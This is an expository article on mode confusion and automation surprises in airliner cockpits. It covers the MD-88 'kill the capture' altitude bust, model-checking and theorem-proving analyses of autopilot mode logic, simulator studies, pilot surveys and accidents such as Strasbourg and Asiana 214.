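# Mode confusion and automation surprises in verified human-machine systems

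## How automation that works as specified can surprise its operator

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that an automated system is in one operating state, or mode, while it is actually in another, and so misjudges what it will do next. It is one kind of automation surprise, in which an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expected. The best-documented cases come from airliner cockpits. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) reports that poor interaction between flight crews and their automation has led to several fatal crashes.

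Computer scientists approached the subject with formal methods, in which they describe a system mathematically and then check, by proof or exhaustive search, whether it has a stated property. Usually they check the equipment, for example whether an autopilot does what its specification requires. This check can miss mode confusion, which can occur even when the autopilot meets its specification. The same difficulty arises with driver-assistance systems and software agents whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, but it is easiest to see in an autopilot, where the rules are few and written down.

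### The kill-the-capture event

Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center published the standard example in 1995. It was one of five altitude deviations recorded in a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. In an altitude deviation, an aircraft fails to keep to the altitude that air traffic control has assigned, and it may enter airspace assigned to other aircraft.

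Understanding the event requires knowing four settings of the autopilot's "pitch mode", which controls how the aircraft climbs or holds its altitude. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets with a wheel. In air speed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps its speed at a chosen value. In altitude hold mode, it stays at its present altitude. In altitude capture mode, which the autopilot enters by itself, the aircraft levels off smoothly at the selected altitude. A separate capture setting, which the pilot arms in advance, makes a climb end at the selected altitude. If it is not armed, a climb in vertical speed or air speed mode continues indefinitely.

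In Rushby's retelling, the crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the capture setting. He selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute and set the autothrottle to hold 256 knots. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for air speed mode, and the capture setting stayed armed. Three seconds later the aircraft was near enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to switch itself to altitude capture mode, which also disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. Turning the wheel selects vertical speed mode, so the autopilot left altitude capture mode, and with the capture setting already disarmed, nothing limited the climb.

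The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

The captain's explanation was mistaken. The capture did arm when he set the altitude, and it was still armed when he pressed the air speed button. But by 5,000 feet the autopilot was in vertical speed mode with no capture armed, the same state it would have been in if the capture had never armed. His guess was reasonable because the mode display would have looked the same either way.

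According to a slide titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot turned the wheel because he wanted a less abrupt level-off. In this account, he first checked the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the mode display. His readings were correct when he took them, but the mode changed while he was reaching for the wheel.

### Modes, mental models and surprises

This sequence can happen without a broken part. The standard reading is that the autopilot followed its design throughout, though the public evidence for that is indirect. Rushby says he does not know whether his description of the logic matches the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann analyse a similar incident on a different autopilot, also called "kill the capture", in which the crew cancelled the level-off by selecting a new altitude. They report that some pilots write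 up such events as malfunctions and ask a mechanic to fix the autopilot, which "always checks OK".

A mode here is a state of the automation, described at the level that concerns the operator, that determines how the automation will respond to later inputs. "Air speed mode with the capture armed" and "altitude capture mode" are different modes because the vertical speed wheel has a different effect in each, even though the aircraft will level off at 5,000 feet in both.

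An operator's mental model is the set of beliefs they use to predict what the automation will do. The captain's model cannot be observed directly, so Rushby proposes a plausible one with two rules: the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture setting controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the capture stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. This model omits altitude capture mode, which Rushby does not consider a fault in itself, because a useful mental model leaves out detail the operator does not need. A pilot might know that altitude capture mode exists and think of it as the mechanism that carries out the armed capture.

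The captain had also just made a correct prediction from the picture. When he pressed the air speed button, he changed how the aircraft climbed without removing the limit, as he would expect under either rule. About three seconds later he made another change of the same kind, but this one removed the limit.

The automation made an indirect mode transition between the two actions, meaning that it changed mode without an explicit command from the operator. The pitch mode became altitude capture, and the capture setting went from armed to disarmed. On the mode display, one window now showed the abbreviation for altitude capture, and another, which had shown that a capture was armed, went blank. Rushby identifies the blank window as the only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to a change of pitch mode. The other window accurately showed that a capture was under way, which probably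 reassured anyone who read it.

Formal analysis represents such behaviour as a state machine, a set of states and the events that move the system between them. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, draw one state machine for the autopilot and another for the pilot's understanding of it. The pilot's machine has three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The autopilot's has four, because the pilot's "capture active" covers two autopilot states, capture armed and altitude capture mode. The analysis then steps both machines through the event.

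| Event | Actual state of the autopilot | State in the pilot's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and starts the climb | Vertical speed mode, capture armed | Capture active |
| Captain presses the air speed button | Air speed mode, capture armed | Capture active |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Altitude capture mode, capture disarmed | Capture active |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed mode, capture disarmed | Capture active |
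| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Vertical speed mode, still climbing | Altitude hold |

As the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the pilot's mental model still correctly predicts what will happen if he touches nothing, but it no longer correctly predicts what the wheel will do. That mismatch is the mode confusion. The automation surprise comes later, when the aircraft fails to level off. An automation surprise can also occur without mode confusion, as when a pilot knows that the autopilot is in altitude capture mode but is startled by how sharply it levels the aircraft.

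The captain learned of the problem from the aircraft's height, which seems to be how crews usually find out. Woods and Sarter (1998), summarising their investigations of pilots and cockpit automation in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, find that crews generally notice a misassessment when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through a target altitude, rather than from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover. An aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute from 900 feet below its assigned altitude reaches it in under fifteen seconds.

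Model checking automatically searches every state that a formal model can reach for one that violates a stated property. Rushby and Palmer (1999, in *Murphi busts an altitude*) both applied the model checker Murphi to the event, and both searches found the sequence from the simulator. The advantage of such a search is coverage. Test pilots in a simulator are more realistic than any state machine, but Rushby points out that they can fly only a limited number of missions, which will cover a small fraction of what pilot and automation could do together. In Palmer's study, a captain happened to reach for the wheel just as the mode changed. The gap of a tenth of a second explains why he could not have seen the change in time, but the same turn of the wheel would have cancelled the level-off at any later point in the capture curve.

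### The human-factors account

Psychologists and human-factors researchers had described the problem before anyone ran a model checker on it. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), argue that when flexible automation offers many modes, its supervisor must know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing in that mode. When designers add modes without supporting this extra work, new kinds of error follow. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) describe automation surprises as situations in which the automation's actions, or its failure to act, catch the crew unprepared.

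Woods and Sarter later wrote that such surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together, and all three were present in the kill-the-capture event. First, the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, as the autopilot did when it entered altitude capture. Second, the operator's mental model is missing something, in this case that entering altitude capture disarms the capture setting. Third, the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, which in this cockpit was a word disappearing from a window.

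On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether the pilot or the machine was at fault. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, explains that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the system's configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different configurations. Woods and Sarter found that designers often responded to these breakdowns by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That may well be true, but Woods and Sarter object to the underlying assumption that either the machine or the human must have failed. They propose treating crew and automation as a single joint system.

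Some evidence suggests that better equipment alone does not make a better joint human-machine system. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* compared airline crews in simulators of the traditional DC-9-30 and the MD-88, its derivative with electronic displays. The differences were generally small, and the MD-88 crews did not do better on any criterion. Because the whole cockpit differed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the autopilot's mode logic.

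### Why a proof about the autopilot is not enough

The autopilot's specification relates its inputs (button presses, wheel settings, measured altitude) to its modes and outputs. Suppose an engineer proves that the autopilot meets this specification in every respect. If turning the wheel during altitude capture is designed to select vertical speed mode, the proof will confirm that it does. Let *m* be the autopilot's actual mode and *b* the mode the pilot believes it to be in. Whenever the captain operated a control in the simulator, the crew needed that control to have the same effect on the level-off in *b* as in *m*. This property failed, and the specification does not cover it because it constrains *m* but does not include *b*.

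No proof about the autopilot alone can close this gap, because whether *b* agrees with *m* also depends on the pilot. A pilot who knows that altitude capture disarms the capture setting, and who has time to read the display, will keep the two in agreement, but a pilot with the two-rule picture will not. The autopilot satisfies its specification in both cases, so the specification cannot imply this agreement. Palmer states the missing property as a requirement on the human-machine system: the operator should know how the machine will behave in the near future.

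Engineers who verify large systems piece by piece have a standard form for this situation, called assume-guarantee reasoning. A component carries a guarantee that holds only if its surroundings satisfy an assumption. The guarantee is good for the whole system once someone has shown separately that the surroundings do satisfy it, a step known as discharging the assumption. For this autopilot the two parts would read roughly as follows:

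- **Assumption:** whenever the pilot operates a mode control, the pilot correctly believes which mode the autopilot is in and what the control will do in that mode, and acts on that belief.
- **Guarantee:** the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude unless the pilot intends otherwise.

Proving the autopilot correct shows that the guarantee holds if the assumption does. Nobody had shown that the assumption holds, and the captain's turn of the wheel is a counterexample to it. Studying pilots in isolation cannot establish it either, because what a pilot believes depends on what the display has shown and when. The display changed a tenth of a second before the captain's hand moved, so even a perfectly diligent reader would have been too late.

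Calling the specification wrong also assumes something about what pilots expect. *Designing automation to reduce operator errors* (Leveson and Palmer, 1997) proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. Turning the wheel would then not cancel the level-off, which would have prevented the event. But this logic is better only on the assumption that pilots hold something like the two-rule picture. A pilot who had learned the original logic, and who turned the wheel on purpose because the controller had just cleared the flight to climb higher, could be surprised by the repaired autopilot instead. The repair demands less of the operator than the original logic did, but whether trained pilots meet even this easier assumption is an empirical question.

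## What simulator studies, surveys and accidents show about pilots

Airline pilots with hundreds of hours on an aircraft often cannot say what its automation will do in an unusual situation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, gathered much of the evidence in three studies of the Boeing 737-300, focusing mainly on its flight management system. Depending on the mode, this computer can fly an entire route entered in advance or hold a single heading, speed or altitude.

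### Studies of the flight management system

The first study was a survey sent to 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. Their ratings broadly matched an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, in which about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand.

Sarter and Woods also asked for specific incidents. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates the climb or descent and flies it. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the displayed descent point, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the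 computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its planned path.

Another 28 reports described mode changes that the crew had not commanded. Most often the autopilot left vertical speed mode because an excessive rate of climb or descent had taken the airspeed out of range. But 54 reports were about data entries that the computer rejected, largely because the airline was flying three versions of the software with different entry formats. Pilots' surprises therefore include more than mode confusion. Only 15% of the pilots surveyed responded, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how many pilots experience them.

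For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 in a simulator. They soon mastered the routine procedures, but many still had gaps in their understanding at the end of the course. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The third study tested such gaps directly. Twenty airline pilots, 14 of them experienced on the aircraft and six finishing their training, each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor played both the second pilot and the controller. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. On seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots showed deficiencies.

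One of these was an aborted takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft drives the thrust levers towards takeoff power and will push them forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step when they described the procedure. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard practice and did not know what would happen without it.

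Pilots also had trouble leaving approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway. They may need to leave it quickly if a controller orders a turn to avoid other traffic. Once the autopilot has locked on to both beams, there are three ways to leave the mode. Only three pilots could name them all, and seven could name none. Some expected to leave the mode by pressing the approach button again, which does not work.

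These were mostly questions about what the pilot would do, and a pilot who gives an incomplete answer might still recover in flight. Two pilots said afterwards that they could have held the thrust levers back by hand. The experimenters also staged a real change on the display by cutting off the beam that marks the descent path, which made the beam's indicator and the guidance bars disappear. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the instrument. The display signalled this change by removing something, as it did in the kill-the-capture event.

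The experienced pilots and the trainees differed markedly on only three of the scenario's tasks. Still, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The sample is too small for precise estimates. Even in a random sample of 20 pilots, 16 failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. These pilots were volunteers, and Sarter and Woods had chosen the tasks because earlier pilots had found them difficult.

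### The Strasbourg crash and a simulator test of it

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter flew into high ground while approaching Strasbourg. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) reports 87 deaths and gives the usual explanation. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. They probably confused flight path angle mode, which they needed, with vertical speed mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night, the weather was poor, and they could not see the ground.

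The control panel made this an easy mistake. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reports that the two modes shared a knob and a display window, and that a single push-button switched between them. The window showed either setting as two digits with a plus or minus sign, beside a small label for the mode. After a later modification, it showed vertical speeds with four digits.

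If this explanation is right, the autopilot flew the descent it was set to fly, and the accident is a case of mode confusion in which every component met its specification. Unlike the kill-the-capture event, it needed no indirect mode transition, because the crew could have selected the wrong mode themselves. But the explanation is an inference, since both pilots died and nobody could ask them what they had believed. Johnson and Pritchett describe the wrong mode selection as speculation. Knowing how steeply the aircraft descended also makes the clues on the panel seem more obvious than they were to the crew.

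Johnson and Pritchett recount two incidents that make the explanation more credible, because the pilots survived to report the mistake. At Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, crews wanted a three-degree descent while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. The Gatwick crew broke off the approach when a ground-proximity warning sounded, but the Strasbourg aircraft had no such warning system.

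Johnson and Pritchett then staged the error for 12 working airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They told the pilots that the experiment was about landing in low visibility with a head-up display, a glass screen through which the pilot can watch for the runway. On each approach, the pilot called out the autopilot settings and an experimenter entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected a descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.2 degrees.

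One pilot noticed immediately and asked for the mode to be corrected. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over only after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were roughly 500 feet above the ground, and the remaining four took no action before the simulated aircraft hit the ground. All 12 said the descent had confused and concerned them. Some had asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle without realising that the autopilot was no longer in the angle mode. The pilots who took over manually did so because the descent was steep, without having worked out its cause.

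The experiment shows how hard this error is to detect, but not how often pilots make it, because the experimenter introduced the error. None of the 12 pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display in flight, and the cover story drew their attention away from the panel. Pilots who knew the aircraft might have done better. Age and flying hours made no significant difference within the group.

### Accidents involving autothrottles and displays

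The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 also involved automation that was working. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected a mode to descend. Because the altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, the autopilot started a climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode that does not control speed. He expected the autothrottle to maintain speed. The aircraft slowed and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three people died.

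The US National Transportation Safety Board found no evidence of a system failure before the impact. It blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. Among the contributing factors, it listed the complexity of the automation and the fact that manuals and training described it inadequately. The accident supports the claim that automation can mislead a trained operator even when it works correctly, though the crew could still have prevented it by watching the airspeed.

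Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009, is a weaker example because a sensor had failed. As the Boeing 737 descended through about 2,000 feet, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus eight feet. The autothrottle responded by reducing thrust to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The crew were trying to slow down, so idle thrust did not look wrong at first. The aircraft then lost too much speed and stalled, and nine people died. The autothrottle followed its rules and the mode display correctly showed what it was doing, so the crew may well have experienced mode confusion. But because the altimeter was faulty, the accident cannot show that a fault-free system could produce the same outcome.

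Displays can have modes too. Many navigation displays can put either north or the aircraft's direction of travel at the top of the map. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) suggests that confusion between these settings may have contributed to the crash of a Thai Airways Airbus A310 in Nepal. After abandoning a landing, the crew flew north into mountains when they should have gone south to try again. The cockpit recording shows that they were confused about their direction, but it does not show that the map setting was the reason.

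### How often surprises happen

Accidents are too rare to show how often pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. Sarter and Woods point out that voluntary reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System are a poor guide too, since they cover only incidents serious enough to threaten safety. Surveys record more of the minor events. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each pilot experiences about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences.

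De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, give more detail from the same survey. In 90% of the events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event damaged an aircraft. They estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. Joris Field's survey of 145 pilots, described in Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, found an average of two mode confusions per pilot per year, with vertical navigation the largest source.

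The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per 110 flights. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it depends on what pilots remember and what they count as a surprise, and those who volunteered may have had more to report than others. More seriously, pilots cannot report mode confusions they never noticed. If the captain in Palmer's study had left the vertical speed wheel alone, the aircraft would have levelled off as he expected, and he would have had no reason to remember the climb.

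### The dispute over causes

The Strasbourg accident is usually explained by a wrong belief about the mode. On this view, a clear indication of the actual mode should prevent the surprise or quickly end it. Critics including Hourizi and Johnson (2001), in *Unmasking Mode Errors*, consider this explanation incomplete. As Bredereke and Lankenau summarise their argument, surprises also come from a "task knowledge gap" and from selective perception, in which people notice the evidence that fits the mode they already believe in. If so, a correct mode display will often fail to help, because the operator will overlook it or explain it away.

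The simulator results fit parts of both accounts. Most of Johnson and Pritchett's pilots had a wrong belief about the mode, as the first view says. But the correct mode was on display, and the pilots who asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle had noticed a problem and were trying to fix it within the mode they thought they were in. This is consistent with selective perception, but the experiment did not record where the pilots looked, so they may never have checked the display. The aborted-takeoff answers are better evidence of a knowledge gap, because a pilot could know which mode the autothrottle was in and still not know that it would push the levers forward again.

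De Boer and Dekker used their survey to compare two broader psychological models of automation surprise. In the complacency model, by Parasuraman and Manzey, surprises happen because people trust automation too much and so monitor it less carefully. In the sensemaking model, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, people interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when what they see no longer fits that understanding. De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions from the models and asked pilots about their most recent surprise.

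| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | It may fall considerably after one surprise | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, 9% a marked fall |
| Who discovered the surprise? | A warning system or the other pilot | The pilot concerned | 89% themselves, 7% a warning system, 5% the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation in that context | 63% system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input, 19% lack of knowledge |

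They conclude that the sensemaking model fits on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Under the complacency model, trust *may* fall considerably but need not, so unchanged trust does not refute it. The second result is partly due to the survey's wording. The question was about the last time pilots had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a person who says that has usually already noticed the problem.

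The third result depends on how one interprets the most common answer, system malfunction. Taken at face value, it supports neither model. De Boer and Dekker read it as a sign that pilots misunderstood the system, since certified aircraft equipment seldom fails. That is plausible and matches Degani and Heymann's remark about autopilots that mechanics find nothing wrong with. But nobody checked whether the equipment in these 180 events had worked.

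Pilots also cited excessive trust and lack of knowledge at closer rates than the paper's percentages imply. The paper reports that pilots mentioned excessive trust or complacency in 38 cases, or 12% of the 315 reasons they gave. Those 38 cases are 21% of the 180 events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is a share of events, as the 63% for malfunctions is, then pilots cited the two about equally often. When the survey asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored 3.1 on a six-point frequency scale and excessive trust scored 2.9.

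The data therefore give good reason to think that pilots have gaps in their knowledge of the automation, but much less reason to dismiss complacency. What a formal analysis can find depends on which cause matters more. A state machine can easily represent a pilot who does not know that one mode change disarms another setting, but representing a pilot who knows this and overlooks the display requires further assumptions about what the pilot notices and when.

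## Inspecting the automation alone for confusing behaviour

Some features of automation have repeatedly confused operators, and a designer can search for them in a formal specification of the automation, usually a state machine, before anyone has flown the system. The search produces a list of the places where the automation has one of these features. It does not require an operator model, which is a formal description of the pilot's beliefs.

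Aircraft logic is large enough to make this search worthwhile. Aviation Today reports that researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found 289 rules governing transitions between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. Most reported confusion also occurs in vertical modes. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) cites a study of 184 incidents from the US voluntary reporting system in which 74% of the errors involved vertical navigation.

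### Six features that tend to confuse people

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and her colleagues drew up the list of six categories that later analyses adopted. Most of the examples below come from two studies of invented but realistic systems. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, models a computer that manages an airliner's descent. *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, by Butler, Miller and colleagues, models a flight guidance system for a business jet. A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's actual position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and calculates the pitch and roll commands needed to correct any difference. Its flight director displays these commands to the pilot as cues.

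| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same input or display means different things in different modes | On the A320 panel, the same two digits could set an angle or a rate of descent |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The automation treats similar situations differently | In a descent, an "add drag" message requires the pilot to use the speed brakes, but a "reduce drag" message requires no action |
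| Indirect mode transition | The automation changes mode without an explicit command | The descent computer levels the aircraft off when it exceeds a speed limit |
| Lack of feedback | The display does not show a change that matters to the operator | The mode display stays the same throughout that level-off |
| Limit on operator authority | The automation refuses or overrides a command | The pilot cannot switch off the flight director while the aircraft is flying too fast |
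| Unintended side effect | A command does something the operator did not intend | On one autopilot, selecting a new altitude can cancel a level-off in progress |

The level-off in the table combines an indirect mode change with a lack of feedback. If the aircraft is still above the speed limit 750 feet before the altitude where the limit applies, the computer stops the descent and resumes it once the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit. During this time, the pilot sees only a speed warning that appears and later disappears, with nothing to indicate the mode change. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when the descent stops and when it restarts, which would tell the pilot about the transition but leave it indirect. They based the model on the MD-11 pilot's guide but made up much of the detail, so the example is not evidence about the real aircraft.

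The categories overlap, and the kill-the-capture event fits at least three of them. The autopilot entered altitude capture mode by itself, the main sign of danger was a word disappearing from a window, and turning the wheel to set a new rate of climb also cancelled the level-off. Leveson's list later grew to about 15 features, according to Rushby.

### Inspecting the MD-88 logic by hand

Leveson and Palmer tried the approach on the kill-the-capture event. They first described the autopilot as a black box, specifying how it responds to inputs but not the code inside. They then read through this description for features known to cause errors. A designer can respond to the findings by changing the automation, the training or the interface.

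The search for indirect transitions is easiest to follow in Rushby's small version of the logic, which has six rules. Four cover pilot actions: selecting air speed mode, selecting vertical speed mode, selecting altitude hold mode and pressing the capture button. The other two cover flight events, nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. The analyst looks for rules that change the mode without being triggered by the pilot, and finds only the two for flight events.

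The analyst then looks at what else those two rules change. Reaching the altitude moves the autopilot from altitude capture to altitude hold, which is what the pilot wanted. Nearing the altitude starts altitude capture but also disarms the capture setting, so if the pilot then selects air speed or vertical speed mode, the climb has no limit. Leveson and Palmer found both the indirect transition and this interaction by reading the specification.

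They proposed two changes, which Rushby restates in terms of his own version. First, the autopilot should enter altitude hold on arrival because the capture setting is armed, not because the pitch mode is altitude capture. Second, the autopilot should disarm the capture setting when it enters altitude hold, not when it enters altitude capture. The capture setting then determines whether the aircraft levels off, and altitude capture mode affects only how it flies the final curve.

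| Event | Original logic | Repaired logic |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude with the capture armed | Enters altitude capture mode and disarms the capture | Enters altitude capture mode and keeps the capture armed |
| Pilot then turns the vertical speed wheel | Enters vertical speed mode with no limit on the climb | Enters vertical speed mode with the capture still armed |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Keeps climbing | Enters altitude hold mode and disarms the capture |

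Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair "may violate other goals or desired behaviors of the autoflight system", and left that judgement to the designers. In their example, the pilot turns the wheel while the aircraft is close to the selected altitude. The repaired autopilot enters vertical speed mode, but altitude capture is still armed and the aircraft is still near the selected altitude, so the conditions for capture hold again. The autopilot could switch straight back, and the two modes could alternate rapidly. Leveson and Palmer suggested that the logic might need hysteresis, a margin that has to be crossed before the system can switch back.

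The warning was justified, since Rushby later used model checking to find another flaw in the repair. Even without that flaw, the repair shows a weakness in the search for indirect transitions. The repaired autopilot still enters altitude capture and altitude hold without a command, so the search returns the same two results as before. The problem was a harmful side effect of one of these transitions, and the repair removed the side effect but kept the transition.

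### Searching a flight guidance system by machine

A person can easily read through six rules, but reading through 289 and their combinations is much harder. In the late 1990s, NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins tried to automate the search for confusing behaviour. They used the flight guidance system from Butler and colleagues' study, a simplified composite of several real systems. They modelled its mode logic, which selects the active control laws, but not the control laws themselves, which calculate the steering commands.

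The mode logic is a set of small state machines that change together. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) describes a version with four lateral modes (roll, heading, navigation and go-around) and three vertical modes (pitch, vertical speed and go-around). No mode is active when the flight director is off. When it is on, with or without cues, exactly one lateral and one vertical mode are active. These rules allow at most 1 + 2 × 4 × 3 = 25 combinations, not counting some sub-states of navigation mode. Fourteen kinds of event can reach the system from the crew, the sensors and the flight management computer.

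Butler and colleagues analysed their version with PVS, a theorem prover. An analyst gives PVS a set of definitions and a claim, and it tries to break the claim down into cases that it can prove. The researchers deliberately stated claims they expected to be false, so that the unproved cases would show where the automation had the feature they were looking for.

One claim was that the mode never changes without a pilot input. Let *s* be the state of the system, *e* an event and next(*s*, *e*) the state that follows. The claim then reads:

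> For every valid state *s* and every event *e*, if *e* is not a crew input, then mode(next(*s*, *e*)) = mode(*s*).

The word "valid" limits the claim to states that the design permits. PVS could not prove it, and one of the cases it left over reads as follows, with the notation simplified:

```
Assumed:   the event is an overspeed
           the flight director was off
           afterwards, the flight director shows cues,
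             and roll mode and pitch mode are active
Unproved:  pitch mode has the same status as before
```

The assumptions describe a situation that can arise in the model and that makes the last line false. The flight director is off, the aircraft starts to fly too fast, and the system switches the flight director on and activates two modes without any input from the crew. Butler and colleagues note that the model was unfinished at this point and that the final design would select a different vertical mode.

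They also looked for inconsistent behaviour, which they found harder to define, and offered two simple tests without claiming to capture the whole idea. One checked whether a button is ignored in some modes but not in others, and the other checked whether a button works as an on-off toggle in some modes but not in others. The heading switch passed the toggle test because PVS proved that pressing it always changes the state of heading mode. The search for ignored inputs found some, including certain turns of the wheel that controls vertical speed and pitch. In the full project report, Miller and Potts list that wheel as a possible source of confusion because turning it changes the mode only in some situations. They also list the similar announcements for armed navigation and armed approach modes, and the system's response to the flight director switch.

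Butler and colleagues also used the same model for ordinary safety checks. They identified over 50 properties that the system should have, for example that the lateral mode is go-around exactly when the vertical mode is. Trying to prove some of them revealed others that were missing from the earlier specifications. This makes the method more practical, because a manufacturer that has already built a formal model to check safety can search it for confusing features with little extra work.

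Butler and colleagues translated an executable model by hand into the language of the theorem prover PVS, which took work and meant the two versions could differ. As the model grew, they also had to write special proof strategies to keep the running time manageable. Lüttgen and Carreno, who describe this kind of analysis as labour intensive, repeated it with the model checkers Murphi, SMV and Spin. They found that all three could represent the mode logic and analyse the properties related to mode confusion, and that the tools had complementary strengths.

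The Murphi model can be used to confirm that a search has found every crew input the system ignores. The first check tests whether every crew input changes the mode, and it fails. The analysts then list the inputs they know the system ignores and check whether every *other* crew input changes the mode. If that check succeeds, the list is complete for the model, which incident reports can never establish.

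Manufacturers also began writing specifications to suit such tools from the start. *Flight Guidance System Requirements Specification* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2003) sets out the mode logic of a flight guidance system in RSML-e, a formal requirements language.

### How much a flagged feature tells a designer

The main difficulty is that many flagged features are harmless, and some are the reason for having automation. An autopilot that levels off at a selected altitude has to change mode without a new command. If designers removed every indirect transition, pilots would have to make these changes themselves at the right moment. Similarly, switching on the flight director during an overspeed may help the crew, and the cues on the display may be enough to tell them what has happened, but the PVS output cannot show whether either is true.

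Definitions simple enough for a tool to check can also miss what the analyst meant. Butler and colleagues define an ignored command as a crew input that does not change the mode. By that definition, turning the wheel of the MD-88 autopilot in vertical speed mode to climb faster is an ignored command, even though the aircraft does what the pilot asked. A better definition would include the target rate of climb as well as the mode.

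A long list of violations may also come from a few underlying problems. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) model-checked the specification of a driver-operated system. They found 23 transitions where the specification allowed more than one behaviour, all caused by three major ambiguities. Another 52 transitions violated at least one property meant to ensure that the system communicates its internal state to the driver. These counts help an engineer repair the specification, but they do not show how many of the 52 transitions would mislead a driver.

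The automated searches cover only part of Leveson's list. Butler and colleagues illustrated two of the six categories, indirect transitions and inconsistent behaviour, and Lüttgen and Carreno checked for the same two and for ignored inputs. Lack of feedback is harder to check because the model has to include the display as well as the mode logic. Unintended side effects are even harder to check because the specification records what a command does but not what the operator intended.

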